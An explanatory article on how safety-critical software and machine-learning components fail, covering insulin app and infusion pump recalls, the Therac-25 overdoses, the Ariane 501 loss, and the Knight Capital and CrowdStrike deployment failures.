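# How deployed software and learned AI systems fail in high-stakes settings

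## What safety-critical software is and how learned components differ

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can injure or kill people, damage property or harm the environment. It meters drugs in hospital infusion pumps, moves the control surfaces of aircraft, brakes trains and shuts down nuclear reactors. Software that routes share trades or carries air traffic data is similar, because its failure can ruin a company or ground a country's flights even if nobody is physically hurt. Programmers wrote nearly all of this software as explicit rules. More recently, engineers have begun to add machine-learning models, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Not all the methods that made the older software dependable work for these models.

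Whether code is safety-critical depends on the system it runs in, so arithmetic that is harmless in a spreadsheet can be safety-critical in a drug pump. NASA, the US space agency, classes software as safety-critical if it does any of five things: causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, runs a safety-critical function, limits the damage if a hazard occurs, or detects a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action. Engineers classify the software by first analysing the hazards of the whole system.

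The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines risk as a function of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and considers a system safe once its risk falls below the level society tolerates. That level differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military use. It is very low for commercial jets, whose fatality risk in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

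### Faults, failures and hazards

In November 2023 the US company Insulet began recalling the Android version of its Omnipod 5 app, which people with type 1 diabetes use to control an insulin pump. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained the problem in *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error*. The app's dose calculator ignored a decimal point when it was the first character typed. If a user typed ".2" for 0.2 units, the app requested 2 units, and ".20" could become 20.

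A *fault* is a defect in code, data, configuration or design, such as the calculator's handling of a leading decimal point. A *failure* is the event in which a system stops doing what it is required to do, which happened here only when someone typed a dose starting with a decimal point. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an *error*, which comes between the two, as a wrong state inside the system, such as a stored "2" where "0.2" belongs. Many errors never affect the system's outward behavior and so never become failures.

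A *latent defect* is a fault already in service that has not yet met the conditions that trigger it. Insulet had distributed the affected versions since April 2023, and a user who always typed the zero could have used them for months without any sign of trouble. The recall covered 28,919 devices in the United States, with two reported injuries and no deaths. The FDA found the defect in versions 1.1 to 1.2.3. According to Insulet's *Medical Device Correction* (2023), the controllers that the company supplied still ran an older version, 1.0.91, which did not have the defect.

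A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm, whether or not any component has failed. It becomes an accident when it combines with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment (Thomas, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* slides, 2013). For example, a pump about to deliver ten times the intended insulin is a hazard. It causes an accident only if the user misses the wrong number on the confirmation screen, the last remaining barrier.

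A system can be dangerous even when none of its components has failed. In June 2025 the manufacturer Baxter wrote to hospitals about two models of its Spectrum infusion pump, the V6 and the V8. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Recall*, some V6 pumps may have carried software meant for the V8, and some V8 pumps software meant for the V6. Each program is designed for its own model's pumping mechanism. On the other model, it can deliver fluid too fast or too slowly, especially over a long run, and it shows nurses different menus from the ones they were trained on. Inspecting the code would not have found the fault, because the pump and the program can each be sound and still be dangerous together.

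### Specification, testing and release

A *specification* is the written statement of what a component must do. Engineers check whether the software meets its specification (*verification*) and whether the specification was the right one (*validation*). Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure either when the service departs from its specification or when the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

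Insulet's iPhone app illustrates the second possibility. In May 2025, about a year and a half after repairing the Android app, the company warned users of a similar fault. According to the FDA, if a user set the phone to a region that writes decimals with a comma, the app did not recognise the comma, and 0.1 unit could become 1 unit. If the specification had required only that the app handle a decimal point, the app would have passed every check against it and could still have overdosed a patient who had changed the setting. Catching the fault would have required asking how people in other places write numbers.

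*Test coverage* is a measure of how much of a program, or of its requirements, the tests have exercised. Programmers often count the share of lines that ran at least once during testing, or the share of branches (the points at which a program goes one way or another). High coverage is useful, but tests can run every line and still miss many situations, because software usually has far more possible situations than lines. In January 2025 Fresenius Kabi, another pump manufacturer, began telling hospitals about two defects in its Ivenix pump, which the FDA described in *Update on Alert*. If staff pressed "Pause Audio" 70 times or more during an alarm, the pump stopped working. If a nurse started a secondary infusion at the exact moment the primary one finished, the pump later went back to the primary drug and kept delivering it until somebody stopped it or the bag ran dry. A test that presses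 "Pause Audio" once runs the code behind the button but doesn't show what happens after 70 presses.

Two practices limit the damage when a fault gets past the tests. In a *staged rollout*, engineers release a change to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. In a *rollback*, they return a system to an earlier version or configuration. The later history of the Ivenix pump shows why engineers want both and the limits of each.

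In November 2025 Fresenius Kabi told hospitals to install version 5.10.2, which fixed two more defects. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Software Correction*, one froze the screen after a nurse entered a rate that had two leading zeros, such as "0010", and exceeded the limits in the pump's drug library. The other made the pump misreport its remaining battery charge, so that it could shut down without the usual warnings. The company had reported two serious injuries. By the end of April 2026 it was writing to the same hospitals again because version 5.10.2 had introduced another fault. According to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, the pump could report a false battery health, typically 69%, and then shut down within five minutes unless someone plugged it in.

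A staged rollout might have exposed that fault on a few pumps first. Staged rollouts catch frequent faults well, but they often miss a fault that appears only on a seventieth press, because a small first group may never trigger it. Rollback would have been awkward because version 5.10.1 still had the defects that 5.10.2 removed. Fresenius Kabi instead told hospitals to keep the pumps plugged in until a further update, which it expected in July 2026.

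### A written rule and a trained classifier

A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than rules a programmer wrote. The difference is easiest to see when a learned component and a rule-based one do the same job, such as warning a nurse when the dose entered into a pump looks wrong.

In the written version, a pharmacist sets a soft limit for each drug, and a short program shows an alert, which the nurse can override, whenever the dose exceeds it. For the learned version, engineers would collect past infusion orders and have pharmacists label each one as correct or mistaken. A training algorithm would then adjust the model's numerical parameters, possibly millions of them, to reduce a "loss function", a score of how far the model's outputs depart from the labels. The resulting classifier would label each new order "correct" or "mistaken".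 It could learn that a dose is ordinary for most patients but wrong for a frail one with failing kidneys, which a single threshold per drug cannot express.

One line of code and a table of limits specify the written alert's behaviour. A pharmacist can read the table, find that the limit for some drug is too high and object before any patient is involved. The classifier's behaviour depends on its parameters, and no single parameter represents "too much morphine". The National Academies committee considered it impossible to inspect the internals of large models for gaps and errors, because engineers can see that a network extracts useful features but struggle to determine how it defines them. Reviewers can still usefully examine the training data, labels and outputs, but they have to infer the classifier's rule from these rather than read it directly.

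A readable rule can still fail. In April 2026 a manufacturer warned hospitals about a pump that, under certain conditions, might not show its soft limit alert before a clinician confirmed the dose and started delivery. The FDA attributed the problem to a software design change. The rule was simple, but the software around it could keep it from working. Because the rule was written in code, an engineer can trace the failure to its cause by following the code step by step to the point where the alert is lost.

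Test coverage also means something different for a learned component. Testers can try the written alert just below, at and just above the limit for every drug in the library, which is tedious but finite. For a neural network, line coverage is nearly worthless because the same multiplications and additions process every input, so a single test order runs almost all of the code. Coverage has to refer to the inputs instead, which makes it hard even to define. The National Academies committee pointed out that a camera image has so many values that every image is far from every other. Many projects also train on data gathered for another purpose, with no clear boundary around what it includes.

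Engineers therefore fall back on accuracy, the share of test cases that a model gets right. Because accuracy is an average, it can hide a pattern of failures. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99 percent of the time but consistently misses people in wheelchairs. A model's mistakes cluster on particular inputs, whereas steel axles break at random. A second model trained on the same data tends to repeat those mistakes, so it gives less protection as a backup than it appears to. Ordinary software has the same problem, since every copy of a program fails on the same inputs.

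Learned components are also less accurate than safety engineers are used to. The committee cited a 5 percent error rate as excellent performance on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, compared with failure rates below one in a billion for critical conventional subsystems. The comparison is loose because errors per image and subsystem failures are different quantities, but even a model a thousand times better would get one image in 20,000 wrong.

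Small changes also tend to have wider effects in learned components than in conventional software. If a pharmacist raises a limit from 10 to 12 units, the alert changes only for doses between 10 and 12. If engineers retrain the classifier with a few hundred new orders, all its parameters may shift, and so may its output for unrelated orders, so they have to test the whole model again. Small changes to an input can matter just as much. Researchers have altered a picture of a school bus so slightly that a person sees no difference, and a well-known image classifier labelled it an ostrich. Small changes can cause serious failures in conventional software too. Leaving out one zero multiplied an insulin dose by ten, and an update meant to fix a battery reading broke another one. But Insulet's engineers could find and repair the faulty handling of the decimal point, whereas nobody can identify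 a particular parameter that causes the classifier to mislabel the bus.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. Installing the pump in a children's ward would cause such a shift for a dose classifier trained on data from adult wards. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a train's detector that finds adults on the track but overlooks children and unicyclists because its training images included neither. Models are also poor at recognising when an input is unfamiliar, so they may give no warning that something is wrong.

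Written rules can also fail when conditions change, as the comma in the insulin app shows. The adult limits in a drug library would be just as wrong for a child. However, an engineer can write "adults only" into the specification and add a check that refuses a patient under a certain weight. A learned model's corresponding boundary is often only implicit in the range of cases its training data happened to cover. The National Academies committee meant this when it described machine learning as not "specification driven", and it is the main reason verification has so much less to check the model against. The chapter recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and building written safeguards around it. For example, the pump could enforce a hard maximum for each drug regardless of the classifier's output.

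### Routes to failure and kinds of evidence

Systems in service tend to fail in four ways. Untested code gets its first real test when a patient or passenger depends on it, as in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s. Deployment errors put the wrong software, or the right software in the wrong place, onto working machines. Legacy dependencies tie a newer system to older code or equipment that few people fully understand. Human oversight fails when the person expected to notice and correct a system's errors lacks the time, information or attention to do so.

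Researchers have learned about these routes from several kinds of evidence, which are good for different things. An accident investigation can reconstruct one failure down to the line of code or the skipped step, but it cannot show how common such failures are. Investigators also mostly take up cases where the harm was large or embarrassing.

Counting many failures shows how often they occur but not how they happen. The FDA opens a record in its recall database when a firm starts to correct or remove a product, so a tally of those records measures corrections and removals and misses any fault that nobody reported. A simple count also ignores the size of each recall, giving similar weight to Baxter's, which listed 42 pumps by serial number, and Insulet's, which covered nearly 29,000 phones. The FDA entry on the swapped Baxter software gives the cause only as "Employee error", which does not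 explain why the factory or service process let the swap through.

An experiment can isolate a cause. For example, researchers might enter wrong doses in a simulated pump, vary only the confirmation screen and measure how often nurses catch the mistake. But the nurses know that no patient is attached, and they probably see more errors in an hour than they would in a year on the ward. Observing systems in actual use avoids this artificiality, but it makes causes harder to isolate because staff, patients and software all change at once.

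Reliability theory can set a mathematical limit on how much confidence a given amount of testing justifies, if its assumptions hold. Incident reports on AI agents (programs in which a language model takes actions such as running commands) are the newest and least settled material. Many come from the user who suffered the loss or the company that built the product, often with no independent check. Engineering standards record what practitioners have agreed to require of one another, and are only indirect evidence about whether those practices prevent accidents.

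## Investigations of code that met conditions it was never tested in

Two of the most closely studied software failures, the Therac-25 overdoses and the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, involved code reused from an earlier machine. In both cases, a fault that had hurt nobody in the earlier machine became dangerous in the new one, and engineers had treated the code's past use as evidence that it was reliable.

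### The Therac-25 and the eight-second edit

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) sold from late 1982. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave massive overdoses to six patients, three of whom died of complications. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructed the history from lawsuits and regulators' files. They could learn nothing about the programmer, who had written the software alone. Their account of the code relies on the description AECL gave the FDA.

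The machine treated shallow tumours with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it produced by firing electrons at a target. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam: magnets to spread the beam for electron treatment, or the target and a cone-shaped "flattener" for X-rays. The flattener absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current. A beam that strong was dangerous unless the turntable was in the X-ray position.

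On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was preparing to treat a man's upper back with 180 rads of electrons. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and a typical single treatment is about 200. Out of habit, she typed "x" for X-ray. She noticed the mistake, moved the cursor up, changed the entry to "e" for electrons and pressed return to move through the remaining fields. The screen showed "beam ready", and she started the treatment. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in under a second to a spot about a centimetre across.

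The cause was a *race condition*, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which parts of a program running at the same time happen to act. It worked as follows:

1. The program stored the operator's first choice, X-ray, in a two-byte variable. One routine used one byte to set the beam, and another used the other byte to position the turntable.
2. The beam routine then set several bending magnets in turn, which took about eight seconds. It was supposed to keep checking whether the operator had changed the prescription.
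3. It checked only while a certain flag was on, and a subroutine switched the flag off after the first magnet. The routine missed any change made in the remaining seconds.
4. The operator changed the mode to electrons. The turntable routine picked up the change and the beam routine did not.
5. Once the magnets were set, the program checked whether data entry was complete. The variable it used showed only that the cursor had at some point reached the bottom of the screen, so treatment went ahead with the beam set for X-rays and the turntable set for electrons. No part of the software compared the two.

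The fault occurred only if an operator went back, changed the mode and returned to the bottom of the screen within about eight seconds. An operator who had filled in the screen many times did this naturally, but a tester typing carefully rarely would. After a second patient was burned at Tyler three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked through the keystrokes with the operator and had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce the error. AECL's engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster.

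### A counter that returned to zero

The last overdose, at Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington State in January 1987, came from a different fault. The turntable had a third position, with a mirror and a light, which staff used to line up the patient. The beam should never have come on in that position. Before treatment, a routine called Set-Up Test ran repeatedly until everything was ready. Another part of the program checked the turntable only if a one-byte variable, Class3, was not zero.

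Each pass through Set-Up Test added 1 to the variable Class3, though the programmer could have set it to 1 each time. Class3 was stored in one byte, which holds values from 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 returned it to zero. This happened on every 256th pass, and on that pass the program skipped the turntable check. Set-Up Test ran several hundred times during a normal set-up.

At Yakima the operator apparently gave the "set" command when the count reached zero, with the turntable still in the mirror position. The beam came on at full energy. The patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the intended total of 86. If "set" commands fell evenly across the count, roughly one in 256 would have coincided with the zero, and a tester would have needed about 180 tries for an even chance of seeing the fault at least once. AECL repaired the fault by giving Class3 a fixed nonzero value.

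### The interlocks that had hidden the fault

AECL had adapted the Therac-25's software from an earlier machine, the Therac-6, and borrowed routines for electron treatment from another, the Therac-20. The Therac-20 had independent circuits that monitored the beam, as well as mechanical interlocks, devices that physically prevent unsafe operation. AECL decided not to duplicate all of this hardware on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead.

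After the Therac-25 accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, wondered whether his centre's Therac-20 had the same editing fault. Its fuses had been blowing and its breakers tripping ever since the centre acquired it, sometimes three times a week when a new class of students started and then not for months. Borger found that the same fault blew the fuses when users edited the prescription in certain ways, which beginners did by accident. The Therac-20's protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on, so the fault was only a nuisance.

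AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors, so it could not have revealed how much depended on those circuits. The analysts assumed that extensive testing had reduced these errors. They assigned a probability of one in 100 billion to "Computer selects wrong energy" and gave no justification for the figure. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but under questioning he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

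The console reported faults as "Malfunction" followed by a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. At Tyler it showed "Malfunction 54" and a delivered dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. According to an AECL technician's testimony, the code meant that the dose had been either too high or too low. The reading was low because the intense beam had saturated the detectors. The machine treated the fault as a minor pause, which operators could clear by pressing "P". They were used to doing this, and a therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. The operator at Tyler could not see or hear her patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. She pressed "P", and the machine fired again as he was getting up from the table.

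### One fix at a time

AECL explained each accident separately, and usually with confidence.

| Accident | Estimated dose (rads) | AECL's position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Marietta, Georgia, June 1985 | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | The fault the hospital's physicist asked about was impossible |
| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | 13,000–17,000 | A faulty switch on the turntable |
| Yakima, December 1985 | No figure; lower than in 1987 | The machine could not have caused the injury |
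| Tyler, March 1986 | 16,500–25,000 | Possibly an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Up to 25,000 in AECL's test | A software fault, once Hager had reproduced it |
| Yakima, January 1987 | 8,000–10,000 | Another software fault |

The Hamilton repair did the most to distort later judgement. AECL could not reproduce the supposed switch failure, and its tests of the switch were inconclusive. It still changed the switch logic and told hospitals that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn a few months later, the staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist wrote afterwards that, given such an improvement in safety, they had not believed the accelerator could have malfunctioned.

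After the Tyler accidents, AECL's immediate remedy was to have hospitals remove the cap from the cursor-up key and tape its contacts open. In September 1986 the company told the FDA that its plan "virtually eliminates the possibility of lethal doses" of the Tyler kind. The fatal Yakima overdose followed four months later. An AECL manager said that the planned changes, which hospitals had not yet received, would have prevented it. They included a circuit that shut off the beam after one abnormal pulse regardless of what the software did, which would have protected patients from faults nobody had found. By then the FDA no longer considered repairs to individual faults sufficient. In February 1987 it had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine treatment, and the final plan that July included hardware interlocks on the turntable.

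Nobody has established which faults caused the Marietta, Hamilton and first Yakima overdoses. An FDA official thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the second one at Yakima. If he was right, the switch AECL replaced did not cause the Hamilton accident, and the fault that did stayed in the machines for another year and a half.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its maiden flight, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 4 kilometres. Investigators recovered both of its guidance units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad and read their memories. Later simulations using the flight's trajectory data reproduced the failure. The technical account in the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) therefore rests on stronger evidence than any account of the Therac-25.

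The guidance units, called inertial reference systems, used gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure the rocket's attitude and movement. Their software was practically the same as on Ariane 4. Before launch, it had to align each unit by working out the directions of gravity and north while the rocket stood still. During alignment, the software calculated horizontal bias (BH), a number related to horizontal velocity that indicated how precise the alignment was. It then converted BH from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer.

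A signed 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values, from −32,768 to 32,767. The Board's report gives no values for BH, so the ones used here are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose BH on Ariane 4 grew by 220 every second after lift-off. When the alignment code stopped after 40 seconds, BH would have been 8,800, just over a quarter of the maximum. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so its BH would have grown by 1,100 a second. It would have been 31,900 after 29 seconds and exceeded the maximum a second later, at 33,000. A computer that kept only the lowest 16 bits of 33,000 would read them as −32,536. The guidance unit instead raised an *exception*, a signal that an operation has failed, about 30 seconds after lift-off in the real flight.

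The engineers knew that such conversions could fail, and had identified seven variables at risk and protected four. They left BH and two others unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent and had reasoned that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin. BH did stay in range on Ariane 4's trajectory. But the source code gave no reason for the decision, so an outside reviewer was unlikely to notice the assumptions behind it.

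The alignment code no longer had any purpose when the conversion failed, but it still had about ten seconds left to run. It was set to run for 50 seconds from the start of "flight mode", which on Ariane 5 came three seconds before the command to ignite the main engine. Engineers had chosen that period more than ten years earlier for Ariane 4, so that a countdown halted in its last seconds could restart without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. The feature had proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but the project kept it for commonality between the two rockets.

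The exception alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to report any exception, store the details and shut down its processor, because the designers assumed that exceptions came from random hardware faults and that a healthy backup would take over. But the backup had identical hardware and software and was measuring the same flight, so it had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the air tore the rocket apart.

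The Board concluded that the supplier would have exposed the failure if it had tested a real unit on the ground with simulated accelerometer signals that followed the Ariane 5 trajectory. The signals have to be simulated because a bench test cannot reproduce a launch's acceleration. The supplier had no instruction to run this test because the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Full-system simulations could also have caught the fault. The project had at first planned to include the real units in them, but in 1992 it replaced the units with software models, partly because it considered them fully qualified already. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop the processors from shutting down on a fault and test the units' electronics on real trajectories.

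### Flawed requirements or coding errors?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies system safety, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements, where the program meets its specification but the specification is wrong or incomplete. She and Turner made this claim in their 1993 article and treated the Therac-25 as unusual because coding errors were involved. In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) made the stronger claim that "nearly all" accidents involving software had resulted from flawed requirements, but she gave no count to support it.

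A fair test of the claim on a single accident is whether a careful programmer, working from the written specification, would have produced the same fault. For Ariane 501 the answer is largely yes. The specification called for the shutdown and omitted the trajectory, and several project partners had agreed to leave BH unprotected, which makes that a deliberate decision rather than a slip. The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors". A range check on BH alone would not have determined what the software should do next, though someone could still object that such a check is ordinary good programming whatever the specification says.

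The Therac-25 fits the claim less well. No specification would ask for a safety check that lapses on every 256th pass, or for a flag that switches off before all the magnets are set. These were coding errors, and correcting a few lines removed them. AECL should have required the beam and turntable settings to match before the beam came on, but using that omission to defend the claim would make it impossible to disprove, because almost any coding error can be redescribed as a missing requirement. AECL also had so little written specification that in many places there was nothing to compare the code with.

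Leveson also argues that software is safe or unsafe only in a particular context, so a good record in one system does not carry over to another. This point about reuse fits both cases better, since the Therac-20's routines and Ariane 4's alignment code were both tolerable in their original systems. *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a separate study by Leveson, found similar organisational problems, including complacency about software risk and poor communication, behind accidents whose technical details differed. Those problems can produce both bad requirements and bad code, so the distinction between the two matters less for prevention than it first seems.

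### A formal model of the editing hazard

One way to deal with conditions nobody thought to test is to search for them systematically. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried this on the Therac-25 in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, using a model from earlier research. They represented the operator's work as four states (choose the mode, confirm it, fire the beam, finished) and the actions that connect them. They modelled the terminal, turntable and beam emitter separately. The safety property was that an X-ray beam may fire only when the turntable is in the flattener position.

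When the operator follows the expected sequence, the modelled machine always satisfies this property. The researchers then added "deviations", extra steps that the original model did not allow. Four states and four actions give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible transitions, which can be combined in an enormous number of ways, so the researchers used a large language model, GPT-5.2, to identify nine physically plausible deviations. A conventional program then checked all 512 combinations of the nine. The machine stayed safe if the operator pressed "enter" repeatedly, but not if the operator selected electron mode and remained at the selection stage, able to select again.

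That result reproduces the dangerous behaviour at Tyler, although Shih and colleagues overstate it when they say it captures the exact race condition. The operator's model has no eight-second window and no flag. It identifies changing the mode as a hazard, but the programmer still has to find out why. It also has no "set" command, so it cannot represent the sequence that led to the 1987 Yakima overdose.

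To build such a model, engineers must supply in advance the states, the actions, the behaviour of the control system, the relevant physical laws in plain language and, most importantly, the safety property. AECL's software had no check for that property, and a team that knew to specify it would already have known most of what it needed to prevent the Tyler accidents. The guarantee also covers only the deviations someone proposes. GPT-5.2 suggested nine and Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the same question, suggested 21, but only six appeared on both lists. On inspection, the researchers judged that three of GPT-5.2's suggestions and 13 of Claude's were not physically feasible. Both models' training data also very probably included accounts of the Therac-25, since it is a standard teaching case, so the experiment is weak evidence that the method would find a hazard nobody has described yet.

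### What this implies for learned models

Neither machine contained a learned component, so any lesson these accidents offer about learned systems is an inference. The closest parallel is a model that performed well in one setting and is then used in another, like the dose classifier trained on orders from adult wards and later used in a children's ward. Its record covers only orders from adult wards, just as the alignment code's record covered only Ariane 4's trajectory. The obvious precaution is the kind of test flight 501 never had, in which the hospital runs the actual classifier on several months of real orders from the children's ward and pharmacists check its answers before any nurse relies on them.

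This matters more for the classifier than it did for the rocket. Once they thought to check, engineers could find the limit of 32,767 in the guidance software and compare it with the planned flight, and the overflow raised an exception. The classifier has no written limit and may not signal an error. However, a learned model may get worse gradually or hardly at all in new conditions, whereas BH worked perfectly up to its limit and failed just beyond it. The accidents are a reason to test the model in its new setting, but they do not show that it will fail there.

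The Therac-20 suggests another risk, which can arise even if the patients stay the same. Suppose the classifier has worked for two years alongside a hard dose limit and a pharmacist who reviews unusual orders. If the hospital then removes the pharmacist because there have been no accidents, it repeats AECL's mistake, since the good record may be partly due to the pharmacist. Before deciding, the hospital should count how often the pharmacist or the dose limit stopped an order that the classifier had passed. AECL could have made the equivalent count from the Therac-20's blown fuses.

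## Investigations of faulty deployments and updates

A release can cause a failure even when the new code is sound. Installing the code changes which versions run side by side, which settings they use and what data they exchange, and some of those combinations may never have existed. If a company has eight servers and each can hold either the old program or the new one, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Testing the new program on a single machine covers none of the combinations that mix old and new.

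The companies responsible for these failures wrote most of the published investigations. They have logs that outsiders lack, but they also decide what to publish. Knight Capital is an exception because a regulator investigated it.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

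The orders came from a router called SMARS. It received a "parent" order, such as a customer's request to buy 1,000 shares, and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had filled the request. The New York Stock Exchange was about to open a new program for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code so that its customers could take part. The failure developed over nine years:

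1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. Power Peg sent child orders while a counter added up the shares already traded and stopped it once the parent order was full.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would no longer stop.
3. In 2012 Knight reused an old flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The flag would now switch on the new code, and Knight intended to delete Power Peg at the same time.
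4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody noticed, because no written procedure required a second technician to check.
5. On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already full.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders and turned them into more than 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

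A staged rollout can reveal a fault only if the first machines do the work that triggers it. Knight had released the code in stages over several days, but this gave it little protection because the exchange's program did not open until 1 August, and the first servers presumably had no flagged orders to process before then.

On the morning of the failure, an internal system began e-mailing a group of Knight staff at about 8:01 a.m. with an error that mentioned SMARS and read "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC thought a procedure for handling them could have prevented the losses. That may be optimistic, since the message referred to a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and someone would have had to remember what it did.

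The attempted rollback made matters worse. While orders were still going out, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg, and customers' orders still carried the flag, so more orders activated it. The same code had been harmless the previous week because no orders arrived with the flag set. To roll back safely, staff would also have had to stop the flagged orders or disconnect the router from the market, and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

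The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the event. That check would have caught this mistake, but an automatic limit on the router would have reduced the loss from this mistake and many others. Knight had nearly all the information it needed for such a limit. The unexplained trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The main monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

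Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. AECL had responded to the Therac-25 accidents similarly, repairing each fault as it appeared.

### CrowdStrike's twenty-first field

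On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC as part of regular operations. The update contained data but no program code, and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it could still crash an operating system.

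CrowdStrike's customers install a program called the Falcon sensor, which looks for signs of an attack. Part of it is a kernel driver, which runs inside the core of Windows, where a serious error stops the whole computer. To keep up with new attacks without rewriting the sensor, CrowdStrike sends it "channel files" containing patterns to search for. The sensor's Content Interpreter compares those patterns with activity on the machine.

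In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This caused no trouble at first because every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor's interpreter never had to look up a value there. On 19 July CrowdStrike sent two new patterns, and one of them had something other than a wildcard in field 21. When the interpreter looked for a twenty-first value in the list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed the machine.

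CrowdStrike had several checks that could have caught the mismatch:

- The software that built the sensor did not compare the number of fields in the definition with the number the code supplied.
- Developers ran 12 automated test cases, all with a wildcard in field 21.
- A stress test used a pattern that matched any possible value, so it did not exercise the field either.
- The first files sent to customers worked, again because they had wildcards there.
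- A program called the Content Validator checked the July file against the definition. Both had 21 fields, so the file passed.
- The interpreter did not check whether an entry existed before reading it.

These checks were not very independent of one another. Three of them passed only because field 21, the last field, held a wildcard, and the Content Validator did not account for how many values the sensor's code supplied. Each success probably increased confidence in the new pattern type, although the tests repeated much the same experiment. One test with an ordinary value in field 21 would have been more useful than all the wildcard tests together.

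CrowdStrike also released the file without the staged rollout it used for new versions of the sensor. The company classed channel files as configuration data and sent them out separately so it could respond to attackers quickly. New versions of the sensor went through long-running tests, deliberate fault injection and Microsoft's certification for Windows. The certification used whatever channel files were current at the time, so it could not cover a file that CrowdStrike wrote months later. The label "data" was accurate but a poor guide to the file's risk, which depended on what a program in the Windows kernel would do with it.

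A staged rollout would probably have worked well here. An affected machine crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a notice of the relevant kind, so releasing the update to a small group first would soon have revealed the problem. Delay is a drawback for a security company because attackers are active in the meantime, and customers already have a growing number of security patches to install. But a short first stage might have been enough to catch a fault this conspicuous.

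CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same day, which protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair those that had crashed. Rollback over a network works only if the failure leaves the machine able to receive it. The driver loads early when Windows starts, so a computer could restart, read the bad file and crash again before it downloaded a good one. Technicians then had to start each of these machines in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand.

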